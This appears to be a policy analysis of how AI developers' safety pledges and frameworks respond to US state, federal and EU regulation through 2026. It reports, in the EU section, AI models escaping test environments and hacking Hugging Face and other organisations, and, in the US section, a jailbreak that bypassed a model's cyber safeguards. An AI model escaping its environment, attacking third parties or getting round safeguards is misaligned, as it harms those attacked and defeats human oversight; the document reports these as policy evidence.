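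OpenAI wrote to Wiener on the same day to oppose the bill. It suggested no amendments and argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because the risks concerned national security. To show that federal work was under way, it cited the executive order, the 2023 pledges and three bills in Congress that it supported. OpenAI said the bills would back the government's AI testing institute, widen access to research tools and improve AI education. None of that would let an official hold back a model. OpenAI may have sincerely preferred one national rule to many state ones, but in practice it was asking California to give up a binding law in return for federal measures that were mostly voluntary.

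According to techyes' *OpenAI exec says California’s AI safety bill might slow progress*, Wiener defended the bill by replying that it asked large developers to do what they had already committed to doing. A voluntary pledge can therefore make a law easier to pass as well as easier to avoid, since a company that has called a precaution reasonable has a harder time arguing that it is too burdensome.

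Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models without considering whether anyone used them in high-risk settings.

SB 53 included much of what Anthropic had requested in July 2024, including the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents. This does not prove that Anthropic's lobbying produced the law, because legislators also had to write something that Newsom would sign. SB 53 is weaker than Anthropic's proposal in one respect, because it lacks the rule on liability after a catastrophe that the company had described as the core of its plan. Anthropic had warned in its August letter that with transparency alone, companies could adopt very weak practices and face little more than public disapproval.

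### Scores for the White House pledges

Wang and colleagues checked how far 16 companies had kept the 2023 commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators quoted from the text, such as whether a company has a programme to detect threats from its own staff. They then searched for documents each company had published by 31 December 2024. A company scored 1 on an indicator if the documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

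The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed less than six months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

That last result resembles what the five premises predict, since good security is expensive and hard for outsiders to see. But a company may have excellent security and refuse to describe it for fear of helping thieves. As Wang and colleagues acknowledge, only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could as easily score zero for not disclosing its security as for neglecting it. Some of the signatories also build few models of their own and have little to protect.

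The scores cannot show whether the pledges changed what companies did. No matching score exists from before July 2023, and a company that had always tested its models gets the same mark as one that started because of the White House. The search also ended three weeks before Trump rescinded the executive order, so it cannot show whether companies became less careful afterwards. Scoring the companies again on the same 30 indicators would help answer that question. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, partly to show whether the commitment changed what they did.

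### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Changes in companies' frameworks are better evidence of whether promises last, because companies publish each version. The first version of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, was published in September 2023. It set out "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs), each listing the safeguards a model needed once it became dangerous enough. If Anthropic could not provide the safeguards in time, it would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

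To meet the policy's ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to make it hard for users to trick its models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. It built classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers for dangerous content, and activated the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when no federal law required them. Holden Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee who helped invent such policies and led the 2026 rewrite, believes the company would not have reached this level of protection without something like the policy. He explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) that the policy gave busy teams across the company a shared goal. He has an obvious interest in judging the policy favourably, but he also doubts whether the protection was worth all the effort.

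Anthropic loosened some requirements well before 2026. In October 2024, about two weeks after the veto, it allowed up to six months between full rounds of testing instead of three, but it kept the pledge to pause. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it removed protection against sophisticated insiders from the ASL-3 security standard. Anthropic argued that the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risk. Karnofsky adds that protecting the weights from them would have been unrealistic in the time available.

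Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause. It separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 whatever its rivals do. Stronger measures, such as security that could stop most theft by foreign governments, are now mainly recommendations for the industry. Anthropic also promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a list of safety goals, which it calls public goals rather than "hard commitments". In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate, but it did not promise to do so.

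Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they argue that the old policy gave it a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would have triggered enormous costs. A report that openly describes the danger may be more useful than a promise the company would not keep. But they point out that a pause would have been a much stronger warning than a report, and that Anthropic still sets most of its own goals and judges its own progress.

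### Clauses about competitors

The pledge to pause had always been conditional. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, worked with Karnofsky on the original idea in 2023 and suggested an escape clause. A developer could continue despite the danger if rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and the developer had exhausted other ways of stopping them, including campaigning for regulation. It would have to admit openly that its own work was no longer safe.

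The first version of Anthropic's policy allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, contained a much broader exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. In that case, Anthropic would also press the US government to regulate AI.

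Other leading developers have similar clauses. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 says the company's adoption of the measures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

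Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy reversed the starting point. Previously, the company promised strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals did not match them. Now it promises weaker ones and will strengthen them in certain situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
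| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay until it can |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor has a clearly better safeguard, available at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard here. It means roughly a model that could automate or greatly speed up the work of large, top research teams. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether one of these situations has arisen. A promise that depends on strong evidence about every competitor may never take effect, because competitors keep that evidence secret. The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

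### Competition or a weaker threat

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. Tests could not show clearly whether a model had become dangerous, so crossing a threshold did not persuade anyone else to act. The political climate was "anti-regulatory". And the safeguards required at higher levels were very hard for one company to achieve alone. The main argument in the policy itself is that if one developer paused while its competitors carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its influence over safety.

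Karnofsky disputes the apparent implication of the second reason, that commitments weaken when regulation becomes less likely. He writes that the change was mainly a correction of design flaws, not the result of a sudden realisation about the chances of regulation, and that he had been pushing for it for about a year. Anthropic's leaders thought that models might well cross the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to build the required protection in that time without pausing, perhaps for years. However, he would have begun pushing for the change around February 2025, shortly after the rescission of Executive Order 14110, so his account of the timing does not rule out political influence.

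The details of the new policy suggest that competition was the reason for the change. Anthropic promised to delay a model if it had a clear lead, which is when it would lose the fewest customers by waiting. A company worried only about the US government would have no reason to make its promise depend on its lead over competitors. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* also reports that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without regulators' involvement.

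State regulation was also expanding, which fits poorly with the idea that the threat of regulation had faded. SB 53 had been in force for almost eight weeks when version 3.0 took effect, and New York had passed its own act. State law might even have encouraged the change, since keeping an ambitious promise in a written policy is riskier once SB 53 makes it enforceable. Anthropic did not mention this motive in its announcement and addresses its legal duties in a separate document, so there is no direct evidence for it.

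The effects of regulation and competition are hard to separate completely, because a law binding every developer would lower the cost of caution for each. Suppose a six-month delay would cost a developer $400 million if its rivals did not wait but only $100 million if a law made them wait too, and the developer values the extra safety at $150 million. If the chance of such a law is 50%, promising the delay has an expected cost of $250 million, so the developer will refuse. It will agree only if the chance is above about 83%. This developer makes promises because it expects a law, whereas the firm in the Segerson and Miceli model makes them to avoid one. Both would promise less as legislation became less likely, so a fall in commitments after January 2025 would not show which motive had driven them.

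The companies' attitudes to legislation are some evidence of their motives, since a firm trying to avoid a law should oppose it and one that wants its rivals bound should support it. Anthropic cautiously favoured the amended SB 1047, and its 2026 policy describes outside oversight of all frontier developers, possibly through national regulation, as probably the best way to carry out its recommendations. But in July 2024 it had asked California to remove the state standards for safety plans, the part of the bill that would have done most to hold its competitors to a common level. It said then that such rules were premature and might make sense in two or three years. Williams and Freund argue that if competition really is the obstacle, the company should be campaigning harder for strong rules than it has.

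## The European Union's enforcement powers before their first use

The AI Act became law in August 2024, so developers in the European Union knew two years in advance when an authority would gain the power to remove their models from the market. Duties for general-purpose models applied from 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could investigate providers, order corrections and impose fines only from 2 August 2026 (Soares, 2026). Models already on sale in August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm newsletter WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

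For a year, developers had legal duties that the Commission could not yet enforce. A company that changed its conduct in that year was not obeying an order, so the change may have been anticipatory compliance. The long notice makes such changes harder to date, because a company could have started preparing at any time after 2024. California passed SB 53 in the same period, and many companies had to prepare for both laws.

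### From a question to a recall

All providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Article 55 also requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to test the models, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, keep the models secure and report serious incidents. The act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

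The Commission's AI Office supervises these providers. It normally starts with Article 91, which lets the Commission require documents and other information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that each request must include a deadline and a warning about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself if the answers are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The Commission may appoint outside experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* dates the regulation setting out the detailed procedure for evaluations and fines to 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers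 began.

Article 93 contains the halt power, which lets the Commission tell a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also tell a provider to comply with its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Before the Commission does any of this, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider then offers to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. This would be much like the mitigation agreements that CFIUS negotiates with foreign investors.

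Article 101 caps fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe up to €600 million. The Commission can fine a provider for breaking its duties, withholding information, refusing access to a model or ignoring a measure under Article 93. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear the reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

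This sequence is close to Ayres and Braithwaite's pyramid, with several steps between a friendly conversation and a recall. However, the act has no waiting period before release. Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but providers do not need to wait for an evaluation or its result. The Commission may therefore often examine models that Europeans already use.

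### The Code of Practice

The act states its duties in general terms, so independent experts drafted a code that explains how to meet them. The Commission published the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties began to apply. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which is only for providers of models with systemic risk.

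A company that follows the safety chapter writes a framework covering at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It decides in advance what level of each risk is acceptable, and continues to develop or sell a model only if the risks stay within those limits. The company chooses the limits, as in the Seoul pledge, but it has to justify them to the AI Office.

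By the time the act's duties applied, 26 companies had signed the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. No leading Chinese developer had signed.

Signing the code was voluntary, but signatories could show compliance by following it, while other companies had to explain how they complied by other means and could expect more requests for information. The Commission also said that during the first year it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Article 101 requires the Commission to take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine.

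These terms link the use of the power to the company's conduct, as the contingency premise requires, though the financial reward may be small. If a company with a turnover of €20 billion thinks that signing will lower its chance of the maximum fine from 2% to 1%, signing is worth €6 million to it. That would pay for a lot of paperwork and testing, but it probably wouldn't cover the cost of delaying an important model by several months.

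Much of the safety chapter also describes things the leading signatories already did:

| Safety chapter | Practice before July 2025 | What the code added |
|---|---|---|
| Framework with limits on risk | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published one; Mistral had not | An unredacted copy for the AI Office |
| Assessment of the four risks | Biological weapons were a common concern, but OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025 | Manipulation as a required subject |
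| Report to the AI Office by the time of release, with a short extension in some cases | Companies usually published a report, but Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared weeks after the model | A deadline and an official reader |
| Independent outside testing | Companies arranged it voluntarily with government institutes and groups such as METR | An obligation, with exceptions for models similar to ones already shown to be safe and for companies that cannot find qualified testers |
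| Incident reports, within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Companies decided for themselves what to tell European officials | Deadlines |

The overlap is partly deliberate, since the drafters borrowed from the companies' own frameworks. Signing is therefore weak evidence that a company changed its conduct. The additions mostly concern who sees the evidence and when. They could still matter, because a company may write a report more carefully if the reader can fine the company for a misleading answer.

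### Conduct between August 2025 and August 2026

Google DeepMind made the clearest change to a published framework. In September 2025, seven weeks after the duties began, it added a danger threshold for harmful manipulation, one of the code's four risks. The company presented this as a product of its own research, and the code may not have been the reason. But the timing and subject are what one would expect from a company preparing for a particular reviewer. xAI published a finished framework on 20 August 2025, less than three weeks after the duties began. It had promised that document at the Seoul summit and missed its own deadline in May, so the new law may have sped up its publication without being the original reason for it.

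Other evidence suggests that the approaching powers changed little. METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks in March 2025, and Williams and Freund counted 12 again in early 2026. The act may still have produced frameworks that outsiders cannot see. The code requires signatories to give their frameworks to the AI Office, but to publish a summary only where this helps assess or reduce the risks.

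In February 2026, less than six months before the Commission gained its powers, Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause. That would not be expected if the threat of a halt steadily strengthened promises. One possible explanation is that the code let Anthropic redefine the risks it considered acceptable, so the company could change its policy and still comply.

The duty to publish a summary of training content is a better test, because anyone can check compliance and publishing a summary costs far less than strong security. According to Mondaq, when the Commission sent its first requests in late August 2026, it wrote to more than 30 companies that had neither published a sufficiently detailed summary nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. These companies had not acted despite a known date and the prospect of large fines. Some may have had only older models, for which the summary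 was not yet due, and many were probably much smaller than OpenAI or Google. Even so, the number is hard to reconcile with the idea that firms generally comply before enforcement powers take effect.

A developer withholding a model from Europe because of these powers would be stronger evidence. Meta's decision to keep its multimodal Llama models from European companies in 2024 is the best-known example of withholding, but it is older and arose from a dispute with data protection authorities.

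European officials' experience with Anthropic's Mythos model shows how much they depended on goodwill before August 2026. *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (Bertuzzi, 2026) describes the Commission as relying on negotiated access to American models. Agence Europe reports that Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to Mythos, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, reminded the public that access would become mandatory in August where necessary. Anthropic may therefore have been cooperating early with a future supervisor, but it also had other reasons to let defenders try Mythos, which was unusually good at hacking.

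In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and hacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials said both companies had told them privately before going public. Article 55 already required the companies to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not yet fine them for failing to do so. Even without the threat of a fine, a company has good reason to warn its regulators before announcing something embarrassing.

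### The first information requests

The Commission used its new powers within a month of gaining them. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first requests to 24 August 2026. Mondaq gives 29 August, but the news service MLex reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026), so 24 August is more likely.

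One set of requests concerned training data and copyright. The other went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and how they monitored models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients. Virkkunen said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had held close dialogue with some of them in recent months, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026).

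Cooperation helped OpenAI and Anthropic less, which had signed the code and briefed the Commission on the hacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found the documents the two companies had volunteered insufficient and sent them formal requests. The Commission sent more questions on 6 November. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), these covered subjects including the number of incidents, their effects in the EU and what the companies had since changed in their risk assessment, security and safety practices.

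Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, and she said that the companies did not always know what their own agents were doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). This is a problem for the premise that the authority can observe the firm's conduct. Uuk summarises an open letter with a related complaint, that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The AI Office has tried to find other sources of information. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes a tool that lets engineers report their employers anonymously, which may help officials as safety directors helped Braithwaite's mine inspectors.

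The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. It relied on unnamed sources, and a spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. By then the Commission had not fined either company or restricted a model.

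The act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Lawyers cited by Constantin argue that this exemption covers the incidents, since they happened during testing. If they are right, the Commission will have little power over testing before release. But Article 55 requires providers to reduce systemic risks that arise from a model's development as well as its use, and Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as failures of risk assessment. The exemption also helps a company less if the model was already on sale.

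### Delay and lenient enforcement

The companies may instead have been willing to sign the code because they expected the rules to arrive late or the Commission to enforce them gently, so that signing carried little risk. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause in the act, including its rules for general-purpose models. Mistral's chief executive was among them, and about a week later the company announced that it would sign the code. That September, Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU's digital chief backs AI Act timeline, spurs standard setters*, reported that the Commission was considering a proposal to "stop the clock", although Virkkunen opposed a delay.

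A company that lobbied for a pause may not have expected to get one. Companies have more reason to fight a rule they fear, and they may prepare for it at the same time in case they lose. *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (Legal 500, 2026) explains that an amending law eventually postponed the rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, but the power to fine providers of general-purpose models still began on schedule.

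Developers had better reason to expect gentle enforcement. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers before the AI Office, found the office's approach very cooperative before August 2026. The office also had limited staff for technical work. Agence Europe put the number working on AI safety at 40 of the office's 140 staff, before the Commission announced another 38 posts in July 2026 (AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026)). Developers could also hope that the US government would protect them, since President Trump has repeatedly accused the EU of using its technology laws against American firms.

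Gentle enforcement can still pose a serious threat, so the absence of fines is a poor measure of what companies feared. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security that he expected more corrective orders than large fines in the first year, but he thought an order to stop using a system could do more damage than a fine. His forecast is an outsider's guess based on earlier EU laws.

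The two explanations mostly predict the same conduct before August 2026. A company that took the powers seriously and one that expected leniency would both sign the code, reuse an existing framework and avoid expensive changes until they knew more. They should behave differently once enforcement proves stricter than expected, because only the company that expected leniency would have much more to do to comply. The answers to the November questions may therefore be better evidence than the signatures of which explanation is right. Even those answers will be hard to interpret, because a company whose models have just hacked third parties has reasons to improve its security regardless of EU enforcement.

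## The June 2026 order against Anthropic and its effect on other developers

The US Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market on 12 June 2026 after about a day of phone calls, whereas developers in Europe had two years' notice of the European Commission's halt power. US officials had already been influencing who could use Anthropic's models since April, apparently without a legal order. Two weeks after the June order, OpenAI limited a release at the White House's request. Official letters and company statements document the main events, but accounts of much of what happened in between come from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute.

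### The refusal over Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026 but did not offer it to the public, because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, the company gave the model to 12 American firms so that they could fix flaws in their own software before attackers found them. The company then added about 40 more after consulting US security agencies, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

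The White House reportedly refused Anthropic's proposal to give roughly 70 more companies access to Mythos. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic's plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* relies on an unnamed official who spoke to Bloomberg, and gives security and a shortage of computing power as the reasons. Anthropic replied, in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), that computing power was not a constraint and that it was still discussing new participants with the government. No legal order has come to light. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Ad-Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins*, doubted that the White House had any legal say, but noted that Anthropic had complied and thought that defying the refusal would have been unwise.

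The administration later approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad. Anthropic then told officials that it had added about 50 more, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls over a foreign recipient of this kind around the start of June. A source close to Anthropic says it withdrew a telecoms company's access without being threatened.

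On either account, Anthropic gave way before the government had used export controls against it. But it had other reasons to cooperate. It had said publicly that Mythos was dangerous, so it had its own interest in keeping the model away from a suspect user. It was also contesting the Pentagon's supply-chain-risk designation in court and needed better relations with the rest of the government.

That spring, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in agreeing to let CAISI test their models, while the White House was considering whether to vet models before release. thezvi points out that these tests had so far carried no consequences. Signing was therefore an easy way to prepare for a stricter system, but a company that just found the tests useful would also have signed.

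### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few Glasswing partners. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the safeguards in the month before launch. Testers from the US and British governments, private organisations and Anthropic had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A source close to the company told Axios that the government knew about the planned release and did not object.

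Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak (a technique for bypassing a model's safeguards) that worked on some of Fable 5's protections against cyberattacks. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak during a call with White House officials about another subject, and they encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

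The next day, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models. At 5:21 that afternoon the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required a licence before any foreign national could use either model and threatened criminal and civil penalties, but it did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the requirement would last until Commerce sent another letter changing or withdrawing it. Anthropic could not tell which of its users were foreign nationals, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

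### Two accounts of the trigger

White House adviser David Sacks said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused (Nolan, 2026, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*). A senior official told Politico anonymously that the administration had turned to export controls only after "begging them for hours" to cooperate. Another person familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

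According to a source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. Another source denied that the company had refused to resolve the issue. These accounts are partly compatible, since officials could have spent hours on the phone and still set a very short deadline. The larger disagreement was about whether the jailbreak was serious.

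Anthropic found in tests that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same software flaws. The Amazon researchers had also got Fable 5 to demonstrate how to exploit one flaw, and every model Anthropic tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but the company also had some outside support. Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and thought the government's response was out of proportion. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter asking Lutnick to lift the restrictions.

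The government has not published its evidence, so officials may have known something that these critics did not. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group of using the jailbreak, but their reasons were unclear. Anthropic said the White House had never raised Chinese access with it. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether BIS had done this analysis itself, he pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that makes such assessments.

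That answer is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account of CAISI's tests. Anthropic says the government's researchers at CAISI tested Fable 5's safeguards from before and after the order and agreed that both sets were extraordinarily strong. Even if that account is accurate, the safeguards could still have had a weakness that worried officials, especially in such a capable model.

The talks may have failed partly because the threatened order gave Anthropic little reason to concede. Officials wanted the company to fix or withdraw the models, and the order had much the same immediate effect as withdrawing them. A fix would have been less disruptive, but Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested one in an afternoon. The company may also have doubted that Commerce would act, or underestimated how long an order would last.

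### What Anthropic agreed to

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington by 14 June, but Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had reached an impasse two days later. In *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, Wingrove and Metz (2026) report that Amodei then stepped back to reduce friction and that Tom Brown, a co-founder, met Lutnick and other officials.

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign staff. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The list contained more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. Other agencies had concluded it could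 safely return, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed, according to Axios' *Scoop*. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring public access to Fable 5 the next day.

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick cited three commitments by Anthropic as reasons for lifting the controls. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, lists them as detecting and addressing security risks, working with the government on protocols for present and future models, and reporting malicious activity. Anthropic's announcement was more specific. The company promised government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also promised to tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, assign staff and computing power to joint research, and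 help write a voluntary standard for the industry.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in the Amazon report. The company says it stops that technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and passes them to an older model. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* expects the classifier to make Fable 5 harder to use for defending computer systems, and *Fable 6 The Return of the King* argues that the change made the safeguards worse.

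The controls could return, because the letter of 30 June lets Commerce reconsider "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) quotes it. Only the second condition depends on Anthropic's conduct, so the company could keep every commitment and still face another order if circumstances changed.

### Anthropic under an order and under threat

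Anthropic switched off the models to obey an order backed by criminal penalties. This shows that the power worked, but not that it influenced anyone in advance. The classifier is similar evidence, because Anthropic built it while the order was in force, to get its models back, although it thought the jailbreak was minor.

Anthropic's conduct after 30 June is better evidence, because the company no longer needed a licence but knew that Commerce could require one again. In the clearest example, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government about giving Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners at home and abroad. If it had only been waiting for legal permission, it could have restored access to all of them at once. Anthropic had also consulted officials about Glasswing before the order, so some of this coordination may have been its normal practice.

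The promise of early testing also continued Anthropic's nearly two years of work with US agencies on testing before release. Some of the new promises go further, such as dedicated teams and a large allocation of computing power, but the company did not publish amounts. Spencer Fane notes that the precise terms agreed with Commerce are also secret, so outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic keeps to them.

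Anthropic also responded to the threat by changing its privacy policy so that it could collect users' nationality, which made a future export control less disruptive to its business but did not make its models safer. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of close to $1 trillion, and Bove points out that investors might dislike the risk of the government switching off its products. During the June shutdown, developers' automated work stopped halfway through, and companies hurried to replace Fable 5 with rival models, some of them Chinese. Anthropic therefore had strong commercial reasons both to avoid another shutdown and to show customers that it had fixed the problem.

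### OpenAI's preview of GPT-5.6

OpenAI never received an order, but Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported on 25 June that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, had asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners. The next day, OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies and said it hoped to release it generally within weeks.

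The restriction is well documented. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* acknowledges that the company acted at the government's request. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were participating. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*, citing The Information). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI proposed names and officials responded.

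The effect of the order against Anthropic is less clear. OpenAI had been showing officials the model for about a month, and a source told Axios that this cooperation began before Anthropic switched off its models, so the order cannot explain why it started. OpenAI may have been responding to the Mythos refusal, preparing for Executive Order 14409, or seeking advice about a model with strong hacking skills.

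The terms of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 preview are more plausibly connected with the order. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had expected it might need to stagger the release, but not that officials would approve each customer and limit the launch to about 20 partners. OpenAI accepted those terms while Fable 5 was still offline. The day after the order, an administration official had told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the government. Two days before the preview began, Altman spoke to Lutnick, who had signed the letter to Anthropic. Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

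OpenAI explained its decision much as a firm bargaining under a threat would. It disliked the arrangement and said such a process should not become the long-term default, but called it "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks". Suppose, for illustration, that a limited preview would cost a developer $60 million in delayed sales, and that an order like the one against Anthropic would cost it $300 million. The developer should agree to the preview if refusing would raise the chance of an order by more than 20 percentage points. A developer could easily believe that refusing would raise the chance that much two weeks after an actual order.

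This calculation does not depend on whether the preview makes the model safer. Officials reportedly stepped in because GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Mythos, not because OpenAI had been careless. OpenAI said the model fell below the "critical" cyber-risk level in its own frontier safety framework and had the company's strongest safeguards so far. Officials wanted to know that the safeguards were adequate, so OpenAI's safety work may have affected how soon it could release the model widely, but it did not prevent the restriction.

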